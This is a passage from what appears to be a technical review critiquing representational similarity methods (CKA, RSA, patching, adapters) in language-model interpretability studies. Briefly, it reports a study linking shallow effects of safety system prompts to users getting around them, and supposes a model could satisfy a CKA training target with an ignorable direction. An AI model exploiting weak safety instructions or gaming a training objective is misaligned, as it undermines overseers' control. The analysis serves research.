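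A second test in the same study does control for length, using six rules of four words each. A linear classifier is trained to identify the rule in one vocabulary, then tested on the other. Random guessing would be right 17% of the time. Accuracy was highest in roughly the same layers where CKA rose, so the middle layers probably carry information about the rule that doesn't depend on the words or the length.

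It is less clear how much of the rule they carry. Each prompt contains two complete examples and the first three words of a third. These three words narrow the six rules down to two, so a classifier using only them could reach 50% accuracy. Only accuracy above 50% would show that a layer carries information from the complete examples.

Another classifier, trained to identify the last visible word, did worse in the middle layers. The study presents this as a sign that information about relations replaces information about words. But both classifiers used only what each layer adds to the hidden state, and earlier information about a word can remain there even when a layer adds nothing about it.

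### Answer formats and attention heads

Changing the answer format keeps the relation but alters almost everything else in the prompt. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested seven relations, including antonyms, categories and past tenses, in four Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each relation appeared in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice in English. There were 50 prompts for each combination of relation and format, or 1,050 in total. Each prompt gave a few solved examples followed by a new item.

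The attention part of each layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, each adding its own vector to the hidden state. Opiełka and colleagues ranked these heads in two ways.

The first ranking orders heads by their effect on the answer. The researchers scrambled the solved examples, so that a prompt might read "House → Cold, Eagle → Small, Clean → ?" and no longer show that the task is to find opposites. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

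The second ranking is a grouped score. For every pair of prompts i and j, they took the cosine between the head's outputs at the last token, $v_i$ and $v_j$. They compared these cosines with a table $m_{ij}$ that has 1 for pairs with the same relation and 0 for all others:

$$\text{score} = \mathrm{corr}\big(\mathrm{rank}(\cos(v_i, v_j)),\ \mathrm{rank}(m_{ij})\big)$$

This is RSA with rank correlation, except that the second table comes from the labels instead of another model. The highest possible score is about 0.60 instead of 1, because the table of labels has only two values and 78,225 of the 550,725 pairs of prompts share a relation.

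A third of the pairs that share a relation also share a format. A head would therefore score about 0.20 even if it grouped prompts by relation only within each format and its similarities for all other pairs were random. Using only pairs from different formats would give a stricter test of stability.

The two rankings have no top-five heads in common in any of the models. They overlap more further down. The last column gives the expected overlap between two random sets of 100 heads.

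| Model | Heads in total | Shared by both top 20s | Shared by both top 100s | Expected by chance in the top 100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 1 | 28 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,120 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 784 | 4 | 39 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 5,120 | 1 | 13 | 2 |

The set of heads that affect answers most therefore differs from the set whose output is most stable across formats, but the top 100 heads in each ranking overlap about three to seven times as much as expected by chance. This may be partly because both kinds of head are concentrated in similar layers.

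Opiełka and colleagues then added up the outputs of the top heads from each ranking. They call the sum a function vector for the heads that affect answers and a concept vector for the stable heads. In Llama 3.1 70B, a relation's function vector from open questions was nearly at right angles to its function vector from multiple choice. Concept vectors grouped mainly by relation, although some grouping by format remained. Some of this contrast is expected, because the researchers chose the stable heads for this kind of grouping and apparently measured the grouping on the same prompts.

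Two controls address obvious alternative explanations. Multiple-choice prompts normally require a letter, but function vectors still grouped by format when the prompts required a word instead. The second control inserted head outputs from one format into scrambled prompts in another, in case testing within a single format had favoured format-specific heads. In Llama 3.1 70B, none of the top five stable heads appeared among the most effective ones in any of the six combinations. This result is convincing when the target was an open question, where the best head raised the probability of the right answer by 12 to 41 percentage points. When the target was multiple choice, the best head raised it by only 1 or 2 points, too little for a reliable ranking.

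In a further experiment, each new prompt mixed examples of one relation with examples of English-to-French translation. The researchers added a vector to the hidden state to push the model towards the first relation. For the item "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave the antonym "sweet" a probability of 2% without an added vector. The table shows how the vectors changed its predictions.

| Format that the vector came from | Largest effect of the function vector | Largest effect of the concept vector |
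|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open questions in French | The start of a French word, +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice | An opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

Concept vectors thus carry information about antonyms that works across formats. However, the researchers chose the strength of the vectors and the number of heads using antonym prompts, so this example probably shows the method at its best. Concept vectors had very little effect when the prompt contained no examples of the relation. They seem to strengthen a relation already in the prompt rather than introduce one.

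For some of the other relations, a head could look stable across formats because it responds to the type of word, without representing the relation. Past-tense prompts contain only verbs in every format, and plural prompts contain only nouns. Comparing relations that use the same words, such as antonyms and synonyms of one list of adjectives, would distinguish between the two explanations.

The choice of input group also matters for an earlier negative result. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, defined a network f as invariant if

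$$f(t(x)) = f(x)$$

for every input x that expresses a concept and every change t that preserves it. They found stable vectors in Llama 3.1 70B for antonyms and categories, but none for "previous" and "next". The stability also depended on the prompt. With one solved example the vectors grouped by format, and they grouped more by concept as the number of examples rose.

The failure with "next" may be due as much to how the tasks were grouped as to the model. In one version, the task was to give the next item in a familiar list, such as Tuesday after Monday. In the other two, it was to give the letter or word that comes after an asterisk in a jumbled row. Knowing the order of the days and finding what is to the right of a symbol may be different concepts that share an English word. The definition assumes that someone has already decided which changes preserve the concept.

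### Matching the inputs of two small models

In mathematics, a researcher can prove that a change preserves the right property. Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, trained small transformers on permutations, which are lists that contain each number from 1 to n exactly once. Each of the 48 models learned to compute one of 16 properties. One is the number of descents, which are places where a number is followed by a smaller one. The list [3, 1, 4, 2, 5] has two descents, from 3 to 1 and from 4 to 2.

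The 16 properties form eight related pairs. One pair consists of descents and recoils. Recoils are the descents of the inverse list, which gives the positions of 1, 2, 3 and so on in the original list. For [3, 1, 4, 2, 5], the inverse is [2, 4, 1, 3, 5], because 1 is in second place, 2 is in fourth, and so on. The inverse has one descent, so the original has one recoil.

Meng and colleagues gave 4,096 permutations to pairs of models and computed linear CKA between the final hidden states of the two models in each pair. Pairs trained on related properties had an average score of 0.14, compared with 0.09 for other pairs (p = 0.015).

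This difference could be due to the permutations' length, which ranged from 2 to 30 numbers. In random permutations, descents and recoils both average about half the length, while fixed points (numbers that equal their position) average one at any length. In every related pair, the two properties depend on length in the same way, so models trained on them may arrange the inputs by length in similar ways without sharing anything else.

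The main experiment removes this problem. The first model always received the original permutation. The second received the original, its inverse, or its complement, which replaces each number k with n + 1 − k. All three have the same length. The following example uses a model of descents and a model of recoils.

| Input to the recoils model | Its correct answer | Correct answer for descents in the original |
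|---|---|---|
| Original: [3, 1, 4, 2, 5] | 1 | 2 |
| Inverse: [2, 4, 1, 3, 5] | 2 | 2 |
| Complement: [3, 5, 2, 4, 1] | 3 | 2 |

For descents and recoils, the inverse is the mathematically correct change and the complement is the control. For six of the eight pairs, the complement is correct and the inverse is the control. In all eight, the correct change gave a higher CKA than both the unchanged input and the wrong change. If either direction were equally likely for each pair, the probability of all eight going the same way would be 2/2⁸, or 0.0078. The control also shows that changing the input doesn't by itself raise CKA, and that neither change works for every pair.

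However, the table suggests a simpler explanation, because the correct change always gives the two models the same answer, apart from one pair whose answers differ by exactly one. A model that computes a single property can work out the answer before the token that names the property, which is where Meng and colleagues took the hidden state. If each hidden state contains the model's answer, CKA will rise when the answers agree, even if the models have nothing else in common. To test whether the models share more than the answer, one could subtract from each hidden state the average for all permutations with the same length and answer, as in the grouped score for topics, and compute CKA on what is left.

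Meng and colleagues found no clear effect in a related experiment, in which they trained models on four properties each and varied how many of one model's properties were related to another's. Average CKA was 0.29 with no related pairs, 0.28 with one, 0.27 with two and 0.36 with four. Only one of the 12 series rose at every step. When the researchers take the hidden state, the model may still have to answer any of four questions, so one answer is less likely to dominate that state. The comparison also used the same permutations for both models, so it did not test whether a correct change of input would help.

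### Moving words within a sentence

Changing the order of words, unlike renaming, usually damages a sentence, so a useful test compares two kinds of damage. Alleman, Mamou and colleagues (2021) ran such a test in *Syntactic Perturbations Reveal Representational Correlates of Hierarchical Phrase Structure* on BERT and four similar models, all small and old by current standards. They used English sentences for which linguists had already drawn grammatical trees.

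Their measure compares each word with itself, wherever it has moved. For a sentence with T words and d features, the distortion at layer ℓ is

$$\frac{\lVert Z_\ell - P^{-1}\tilde Z_\ell \rVert_F}{\sqrt{Td}}$$

Here $Z_\ell$ holds the hidden states of the original sentence and $\tilde Z_\ell$ those of the reordered one, with every feature rescaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. $P^{-1}$ puts the words back in their original order. The measure is 0 if the hidden states did not change and about √2 if the two sets are unrelated. Unlike CKA, it detects a shift or rotation of all the hidden states.

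The first experiment cut sentences into blocks of one to seven words and shuffled the blocks. Shuffling single words distorted the hidden states from the early layers onwards, while shuffling longer blocks had little effect until the deeper layers. BERT's early layers therefore seem to depend mostly on nearby words, and later layers on longer stretches of text.

The second experiment swapped two stretches of a sentence. The distortion was smaller when both stretches were complete grammatical phrases than when they were not, even though the stretches had the same lengths in both cases. The difference also appeared in the words that stayed in place, so it doesn't come only from the words that moved.

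The third experiment controlled most tightly for how far words move, because it swapped only neighbouring words. In "The old sailor mended a torn net", "old" and "sailor" are in the same noun phrase, but "mended" is in the verb phrase, so it is farther from "sailor" in the grammatical tree. Swapping either "old" and "sailor" or "sailor" and "mended" moves each word by one place, but swaps across phrases caused more distortion. The distortion grew with the distance between the words in the tree, and this relationship became stronger in deeper layers.

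Alleman and colleagues ruled out two other explanations. Words in the same phrase often occur together, so the researchers compared word pairs that are equally likely to occur together, and the effect remained. In untrained copies of the models, distortion was the same for every kind of swap and at every layer, so the transformer architecture alone does not produce the pattern.

The co-occurrence check covers only the two swapped words, so the probability of the whole new sentence remains a possible confound. Swapping two phrases often gives a grammatical sentence, even if an odd one ("A torn net mended the old sailor"), while swapping stretches that cut across phrases usually gives nonsense. BERT could be reacting to improbable text, as GPT-2 did when Chan and colleagues inserted surprising tokens. Comparing swaps that make the sentence equally improbable would show whether the syntax tree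 has a separate effect.

Changes in attention give some idea of how the distortion arises. Swapping words further apart in the tree usually changed the attention weights more, and controlling for this change weakened the link between tree distance and distortion but did not remove it. However, if swaps distort the hidden states by making the text improbable, that effect could also occur through attention.

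### The same argument on different topics

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) reversed the design in *The Geometry of Reasoning* by keeping a text's logical structure and changing its content. They took 30 logical arguments of 8 to 16 steps and had a language model rewrite each one for 20 topics, such as weather and sports, in English, Chinese, German and Japanese.

They averaged the final-layer hidden states of the tokens in each step of an argument, with all the earlier steps still in the prompt. This gives a series of positions $y_1, y_2, \dots$ for every text. They compared texts by the cosine between positions, the cosine between the moves from one position to the next ($y_t - y_{t-1}$), and the correlation between curvatures. The curvature at three successive positions is 1 divided by the radius of the circle through them, so it is high where the path bends sharply.

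The table gives the averages for Qwen3 0.6B. In the shuffled version, the steps of each argument are in random order.

| What is compared | Same logic | Same topic | Same language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Moves | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Curvature | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Positions, steps shuffled | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.81 |
| Moves, steps shuffled | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Curvature, steps shuffled | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

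Positions are most alike for texts in the same language, while moves and curvature are most alike for texts with the same logical structure. Five other models with up to 8 billion parameters gave similar results. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models learn logical structure from predicting the next token, and that this challenges the view that models only imitate the surface of language.

Part of the pattern follows from subtraction. Suppose that each position is the sum of a fixed part c, which depends on the language and topic, and a part $u_t$ that depends on the step. Then

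$$y_t - y_{t-1} = (c + u_t) - (c + u_{t-1}) = u_t - u_{t-1}$$

The fixed part cancels out of every move, regardless of what the model has learned about logic. It doesn't affect curvature either, because curvature depends only on distances between positions. So the low scores for language and topic in these rows are unsurprising.

The form of the sentences might explain why texts with the same logic have similar moves, though subtraction doesn't. All versions of an argument come from one template, so if the fourth step is a long "if … then" sentence in one version and the fifth is a short conclusion, the same is probably true in the others. Each position is an average over tokens, so a short step gives a noisier position, which affects the distances and the curvature around it. Two texts with the same pattern of long and short steps could therefore have correlated curvatures even if the model's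 hidden states didn't encode the logic.

The shuffled version doesn't rule this out. It shows that the order of the steps matters, but shuffling also destroys the match between sentence types and lengths. A better control would change one premise so that the conclusion no longer follows, while keeping every sentence's type, length and position. If the moves and curvatures stayed as similar as before, they would reflect the form of the sentences rather than whether the argument is valid.

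A cosine of 0.17 corresponds to an angle of about 80 degrees, so moves in texts with the same logic are still nearly at right angles on average. The correlation for curvature is much higher, but sentence length could affect curvature more easily than it could affect the other measures.

### How many layers a system prompt alters

A system prompt is an instruction that a developer places before the user's message, which changes the framing without changing the question. Usama and Chang measured its effect in 17 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, using 20 short system prompts and 100 general questions. For each question, they computed linear CKA between the hidden states of its tokens with and without the system prompt. They counted a layer as altered if its average score over the questions was below 0.95.

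The share of altered layers ranged from 4% in Qwen-2.5-1.5B to 69% in OLMo-2-7B, and also depended on the kind of instruction. The table gives averages over the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters.

| Kind of system prompt | Share of layers altered |
|---|---|
| Persona, such as a Shakespearean actor | 50% |
| Output format | 45% |
| Restriction to a subject area | 26% |
| Safety | 7% |
| Minimal | 5% |

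Two larger models showed the same contrast. Persona prompts altered 82% of the layers in LLaMA-3.1-70B and 33% in Qwen-2.5-72B, while safety prompts altered 9% and 5%. Usama and Chang conclude that safety instructions register in models but have only a shallow effect, and that this helps explain why users can so often get around these instructions.

Any system prompt moves the question to a later position and gives its tokens more text to attend to. The minimal prompts are the most useful control because they show that these changes alter few layers. Prompt length doesn't explain the gap between the persona and safety prompts either, since the safety prompts were slightly longer on average (15.0 tokens compared with 13.8).

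Another check is weaker than Usama and Chang suggest. Split-half comparisons under identical prompts gave an average CKA of 0.997 with a standard deviation of 0.003. They say the threshold of 0.95 is about 300 standard deviations below this average, but by these figures it is about 16. That is still enough to rule out random variation as the reason for a drop below 0.95, but it doesn't show that a layer scoring above 0.95 has stayed the same.

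Such scores may be easy to reach because each one uses only the tokens of a single question. With 20 tokens and 4,096 features, the chance level could be as high as 0.995, and even a much lower chance level could hide real changes. Combining the tokens of all 100 questions in one activation matrix and using debiased CKA would largely solve this problem.

The threshold can also exaggerate a moderate difference between prompts, because CKA barely falls when the hidden states change only a little. Suppose a safety prompt lowered CKA to 0.98 in every layer and a persona prompt lowered it to 0.92. The count would be 0% of layers for the safety prompt and 100% for the persona prompt. Converted to angles, the scores are 11 and 23 degrees, so the persona prompt would have changed the arrangement of hidden states only about twice as much. Reporting the average angle in each layer would avoid this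 effect.

Usama and Chang also compared safety prompts with a prompt that told the model it had no restrictions. Across layers, the CKA scores for the two kinds of prompt had a correlation of 0.997, which they interpret as nearly identical processing. But this correlation shows only that the scores fall in the same layers by proportionate amounts. The correlation could be just as high if the two kinds of prompt moved the hidden states in opposite directions. Comparing the directions of movement would test the claim.

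The simplest explanation for the low safety scores is the choice of questions, which covered factual recall, reasoning, creative writing and following instructions. An instruction to speak like a Shakespearean actor affects the answers to all of these, but an instruction to refuse harmful requests should change almost nothing about the answer to a geography question. Even a model that handled safety instructions perfectly could therefore get low scores. Testing whether these instructions affect only a few layers when they matter would require repeating the measurement with requests that the model is supposed to refuse.

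## Whether stable hidden states mean stable behaviour

People usually compare hidden states to learn about behaviour. They would like to conclude that a model's answer will stay the same if a paraphrase barely changes its hidden states, or that two models reason alike if their hidden states are similar. Many also treat a large change in the hidden states as a sign of a likely error.

A model's answer can change when its hidden state barely moves, and stay the same when the hidden state moves a long way. Suppose a model answers "yes" when the second entry of a two-entry hidden state is positive, and "no" otherwise. One input has the hidden state (100, 0.5). An edit that moves it to (100, −0.5) leaves a cosine similarity of 0.99995, but the answer changes. Another edit moves it to (−100, 0.5), which gives a cosine similarity of −0.99995, but the answer stays the same. Whether the answer changes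 depends on how far the hidden state moves along the direction that later layers use, and how close it was to the threshold. A general similarity score measures neither, so experiments are needed to find out how well such scores track behaviour in real networks.

### Testing the measures against behaviour

Ding and colleagues set out such a test in 2021. They wanted a measure to be sensitive to changes that affect what a network can do, and specific, meaning that it ignores changes that don't. Their procedure has four steps:

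1. Collect hidden states from many versions of a network.
2. Take the version with the highest accuracy on some task as the reference.
3. For every other version, compute the distance from the reference and the difference in accuracy.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the distances and the differences in accuracy.

The table gives results for versions of BERT.

| What differs between versions | Accuracy on | Procrustes | Linear CKA | PWCCA |
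|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and number of directions deleted | Sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The third row is the most encouraging. It covers 100 copies of BERT trained with different random seeds to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They did about equally well on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on misleading ones ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. The hidden states came only from ordinary sentences, yet they still tracked these differences. Ding and colleagues conclude that similarity measures can detect differences on unfamiliar data without access to that data. This is harder in practice, because step 2 uses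 accuracy on the misleading sentences to choose which copy to measure the distance from.

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of testing to 24 measures, 14 network designs and seven datasets of texts, images and graphs (sets of linked items, such as papers that cite each other). Two of its six tests correlate similarity with differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. Three check whether a measure can separate groups of models trained differently, with partly random labels, artificial clues that give away the label, or altered training examples. The last checks whether layers further apart in a network are scored as less similar. The table shows where some of the measures placed when ordered by their median rank across tests.

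| Measure | Language | Vision | Graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 1st | 8th | 11th |
| Distance correlation | 2nd | 2nd | 3rd |
| Jaccard similarity of nearest neighbours | 12th | 1st | 7th |
| Second-order cosine similarity | 11th | 5th | 1st |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | 7th | 6th | 10th |

No measure ranks first in all three domains, but distance correlation ranks second or third in each. It is calculated the same way as linear CKA, but from distances instead of squared distances, which gives very distant inputs less influence. For language models, Klabunde and colleagues recommend either distance correlation or linear CKA.

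Even the best-ranked measure can predict behaviour poorly. For BERT on film reviews, linear CKA had a rank correlation of 0.48 with differences in the output probabilities, but −0.06 with differences in accuracy. The highest correlation any measure had with differences in accuracy for BERT was 0.35. Each correlation is based on about 45 pairs of models, so the best of 24 useless measures would reach about 0.3 by chance if the pairs and the measures were independent.

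In 2026, Khandait and Gerken ran the same tests on their version of CKA, which multiplies tables from several layers. On film reviews, its correlation with accuracy differences was 0.43 for BERT and 0.58 for SmolLM2, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. Both correlations were higher than those of all 24 earlier measures, though only by 0.01 for SmolLM2. On a second language dataset, with the same choice of layers, the correlations fell to −0.09 and 0.02, below plain CKA's 0.18 and 0.22. Khandait and Gerken chose the layers separately for each design and test, which may explain some of the success on film reviews. Results on graphs were mixed, and they accept that no measure does well everywhere.

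Their measure also raised the correlation on the antonym test from 0.24 to 0.41, but the comparison is not quite fair to the older measures. The new score combines all eight layers and gets one correlation, while the older scores get a separate correlation for each layer, which the test then averages. Averaging CKA over the layers first might also have reduced the noise.

Neither benchmark compares an anchor with its variants. Even the test with altered training examples computes hidden states on unaltered inputs. The benchmarks therefore show how well similarity between models tracks their behaviour, but not whether stable hidden states within one model predict stable answers.

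### Similar hidden states on problems that models fail

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) tested whether language models with similar hidden states also reason alike. They used 800 problems, 200 each on school mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. They compared every pair of 14 models, which had up to 14 billion parameters, by computing linear CKA on the hidden states at the last token of the prompt.

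The average similarity score was 0.897 on the 201 problems that at most four models solved, and 0.830 on the 224 problems that at least ten solved. Two models with about 70 billion parameters showed a similar gap. Usama and Chang argue that if similarity came from a shared and accurate picture of the world, it should be highest on the problems that models solve.

Fewer inputs inflate ordinary CKA, but using 201 problems instead of 224 explains at most 0.015 of the gap of 0.067. Even if the score of 0.830 came entirely from chance inflation, it would rise only to about 0.845 with 201 problems, according to the formula given earlier.

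The mix of problems is a more serious concern. The gap differs greatly between the four subjects.

| Subject | CKA on hard problems minus CKA on easy ones |
|---|---|
| Science | +0.110 |
| Misconceptions | +0.084 |
| Everyday situations | +0.007 |
| Mathematics | −0.122 |

These four gaps average 0.020, less than a third of the gap for all problems together. The hard and easy sets probably contain the subjects in different proportions. If every model separates mathematics problems from multiple-choice questions along one large direction, a set with an even mix will get a higher CKA than a set of mostly one kind. Shuffling the difficulty labels within each subject would show how much of the overall gap comes from the mix.

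Sample size could also matter more within a subject than overall, because the hard and easy sets may differ greatly in size. Suppose the true similarity is 0.5 and a layer effectively uses 200 directions. The expected CKA is then 0.95 with 20 problems and 0.86 with 80, a gap about as large as those in the table. If most models failed at mathematics, the few easy mathematics problems would get an inflated score, which might explain why the gap reverses. Usama and Chang instead explain the reversal by arguing that arithmetic has few correct methods, so successful models must work alike. They repeated the analysis on smaller random samples of problems, but this shrinks the hard and easy sets in proportion and so cannot reveal an imbalance between them. Computing debiased CKA on hard and easy sets of equal size would distinguish between these explanations.

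The study comes closest to testing whether similar hidden states mean similar behaviour when it splits the problems by whether two models gave the same answer. The average CKA was 0.906 when the answers matched and 0.951 when they differed. At face value, similar hidden states do not go with similar answers, but the number of problems in each set varies between pairs of models, so the smaller set's score may again be inflated.

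### Early and late layers

Usama and Chang also divided each model's layers at a decision point, the first layer from which a classifier could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. Average CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. Both scores use the same problems, so the number and mix of problems cannot explain the gap.

They call this a generation gap, but all the hidden states come from the end of the prompt, before the model writes anything. The later layers prepare a prediction of the next token from the model's vocabulary, and two models could do this differently and still give the same answer. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because the same paper reports a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274. The direction of the gap is at least compatible with *Plato's Key*, in which the recipient's own later layers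 produced the answer.

Untrained copies of the models had an average CKA of 0.864 with each other, compared with 0.612 for the trained models. Two models can therefore score above 0.8 even if neither can reason.

A further experiment tested whether the models use the information they share. A classifier trained to predict one model's correct answers was 66% accurate on another model, only slightly better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions this classifier used changed 1.5% of answers in one version of the test and 5.5% in another. Usama and Chang conclude that models share information about correctness without using it. But the classifier may be detecting which kinds of problem a model tends to get wrong. A model doesn't need that information to solve a problem, which would explain why removing it had little effect.

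### When a changed name changes the answer

The inference is easier to test within one model, because only the input changes. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) made 677 pairs of school mathematics problems. In 341 pairs they replaced the characters' names, and in 336 they changed how numbers were written, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". Neither change affects the correct answer. The table shows how often a model solved the original but failed the variant.

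| Model | Changed names | Changed number formats |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.3% | 63.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.5% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.2% | 39.6% |

These rates seem too high. Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, tested Llama-3-8B on problems from the same benchmark and found that it kept 87% to 90% of its correct answers when the text contained typing errors. It would be strange if "5 dollars" caused more errors than misspelt words. Scoring could explain part of the difference, because a model that reads "5 dollars" may write "dollars" after its final number, and a strict scoring program might reject that answer. Checking a sample of the failed answers by hand would show whether this guess is right.

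To see how the hidden states changed, Han and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the hidden state at an earlier layer. This gives the token the model would predict if it stopped there. They looked for the first layer at which the original and the variant gave different tokens. In Mistral-7B, this layer was on average 9.1 for pairs where the answer became wrong and 11.6 for the other pairs. In the other two models, the difference was similar, at about two layers. Predictions in the middle of the network often differ even when the final answer stays the same.

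They also measured how often the difference between the two predictions grew from one layer to the next. The probability that this measure ranked a random failure above a random success was 0.68 for Mistral-7B, 0.59 for Llama-3-8B and 0.56 for Qwen2.5-7B, where guessing would give 0.5.

Labiosa and colleagues found a link of similar strength using a different score, one minus the cosine between the average hidden states of the clean and damaged texts. In the last layers of the 3.8-billion-parameter model Phi-3.5, this score was typically 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations higher when the damage caused an error. If the scores follow normal distributions, a failure would score higher than a success 61% to 66% of the time. In both studies, errors were somewhat more likely when the hidden states changed more, but the size of the change was far from enough to identify which answers would fail.

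The model with the more stable hidden states can even be the less reliable one. When the text contained typing errors, the final hidden states of Llama-3-8B changed four to five times as much as those of Phi-3.5 by this score. Yet Phi-3.5 kept only 60% to 72% of its correct answers, far fewer than Llama-3-8B. This may be partly because cosines between averages depend on how large a shared direction each model's hidden states have, so the two models' scores are not on the same scale.

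Neither study used CKA. CKA gives one score for a whole set of inputs, so it cannot predict whether a particular answer will change. To test whether CKA is related to answer changes, one could compute matched CKA separately for pairs whose answers changed and pairs whose answers stayed the same, with the same number of pairs in each set.

### The layer that changes most and the layer that matters

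Activation patching runs a model on the changed input but replaces some of its hidden states with those from the original input. If this restores the original answer, the change in those hidden states contributed to the error.

Labiosa and colleagues patched one layer at a time. In Llama-3-8B, patching worked best at layer 1 and remained useful up to layer 8, while the hidden states changed most in the late layers. In both Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5, patching tended to work less well at layers whose hidden states changed more, with rank correlations between −0.72 and −0.88. Neighbouring layers are so alike that these correlations are based on the equivalent of only three to five independent observations, so their exact values are unreliable.

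A change in the hidden states can be largest well after the layer where it began. Suppose a typo changes the hidden state at layer 1 by one unit and every later layer doubles the change. The change at layer 4 is then eight units, the largest so far, but layer 4 has only enlarged a difference that came from layer 1.

Patching is also biased towards early layers when the model writes a long answer. Each new token draws on the prompt's hidden states at every layer. If a patch restores the whole prompt at layer 1, all later layers receive clean hidden states. A patch at layer 30 leaves the damaged states of the first 29 layers in place, and later tokens can draw on them. In a model where changes grow with depth, this bias alone could produce a negative correlation. It doesn't explain the result for Phi-3.5, where the changes start large and then shrink.

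Han and colleagues used patching to test whether an error depends on one place in the network. Patching restored the right answer in 43 of 60 cases in Llama-3-8B, 3 of 60 in Mistral-7B and none of 60 in Qwen2.5-7B. They conclude that errors are localised in Llama and spread out in the other two models.

As a control, Labiosa and colleagues also patched all the layers at once, which should restore nearly every answer if the procedure works. It restored 90% in Llama-3-8B, but only 67% in Qwen2.5-7B and at most 65% in a newer version of Mistral-7B, so they treat their patching results for those two models as unreliable. The contrast between the models may therefore come partly from the method. In a second control, patching random noise into the larger Qwen2.5-14B restored 20.5% of answers, so some errors are apparently marginal enough for an arbitrary disturbance to reverse them.

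The same thing may have happened when Han and colleagues switched off parts of layers. For 29 of 60 problems in Qwen2.5-7B, switching off the feed-forward part of at least one layer restored the answer, although patching had restored none. Some of these successes are probably luck, because each problem allowed 28 attempts, one per layer. Repeating the test with random disturbances of the same size would show how many successes to expect from luck.

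### Where a repair works

Patching uses the original hidden state, which is not available when a user types a damaged question. A practical repair must use a learned correction that works on any input. Labiosa and colleagues trained adapters (small additions to a model's weights) in a few neighbouring layers at a time to help models solve damaged mathematics problems. The table gives the change in accuracy on damaged problems, in percentage points.

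| Layers with an adapter | Phi-3.5 | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First five | −1.4 | −0.6 | −2.5 |
| Worst group | −5.3 | −7.8 | −6.4 |
| Deepest group | +0.2 | +0.3 | +1.1 |
| All layers | −8.6 | −13.6 | −9.9 |

Early adapters do harm, possibly because they also alter inputs the model already handles well, and every later layer receives the altered result. On clean text, adapters in earlier layers disturbed the rest of the network more, which supports this explanation.

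Labiosa and colleagues conclude that the worst layers for an adapter are those that change most and those where patching works, but their results only partly support this. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the hidden states changed most in the late layers, where adapters did least harm. Patching worked in early layers, but adapters in the first five layers did not do the most harm in any of the three models. The training itself may also have been harmful, since adapters in all layers lowered accuracy on clean problems by 8 to 14 points. The experiment better supports the conclusion that successful patching does not show where to train a repair.

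Han and colleagues' results also show that errors are much easier to find than to repair. In Llama-3-8B, patching restored 72% of the answers they examined, but their best repair, which added the average difference between the hidden states of originals and variants, fixed 12% of errors. The same kind of repair fixed 7% in Qwen2.5-7B and 5% in Mistral-7B. They take this ranking of the models as support for their classification of errors, but the difference between Llama and Qwen is small enough to be due to chance.

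### Similarity as a training target

If CKA measured how differently two models work, training a model to have a low CKA with another should make it behave differently. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, tried this as a way to build groups of models that learn different things from the same data. Each new model had to minimise

$$\text{task error} + \gamma \times \text{average CKA with an earlier model}$$

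where γ sets the importance of being different. The calculation compared the two models' middle layers on each batch of training examples.

Training a group of image classifiers to lower their CKA produced features that transferred better to a new set of pictures, with an accuracy of 35.7% compared with 29.8% for models that differed only in their random seeds. The same approach lowered CKA in small language models trained on simple stories but did not improve their performance on encyclopedia text, where the group's error was 7.69, compared with 7.68 for ordinary models. Four other ways of applying CKA did no better.

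Yunis then compared gradients, which show how a change in each hidden state would affect the model's prediction error. CKA between the gradients of different language models stayed high, even though CKA between their hidden states was low. Yunis infers that the models had learned to satisfy the target without changing their predictions much. The evidence is indirect, because gradients can be similar when predictions differ, and two groups with equal error can make different mistakes. Comparing the models' next-token probabilities would be more direct.

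A model could satisfy such a target by adding one very large direction to its hidden states that later layers can ignore. Each batch had 64 texts, and joining the hidden states of all the tokens in a text gave nearly 200,000 features. If the earlier model places all 64 texts at about equal distances from one another, and the direction added by the new model spreads them out in any pattern, CKA falls to about $1/\sqrt{63}$, or 0.13. The same weakness lets a few outliers control the score, but here the training objective rewards exploiting it. Whether the language models used this method is unknown.

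Training for higher similarity can fail too. Labiosa and colleagues added a penalty that kept the hidden states of a model with an adapter close to those of the original model. On damaged problems, the resulting model was 3.5 points less accurate than the original when both had enough room to finish their answers. In a direct comparison, the penalty lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 3.9 points. An earlier test had shown a gain of 7.3 points over the original model, but it measured behaviour wrongly. It cut answers off after 100 tokens and scored unfinished ones as empty, which favoured models that wrote shorter answers.

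### The case for using the scores anyway

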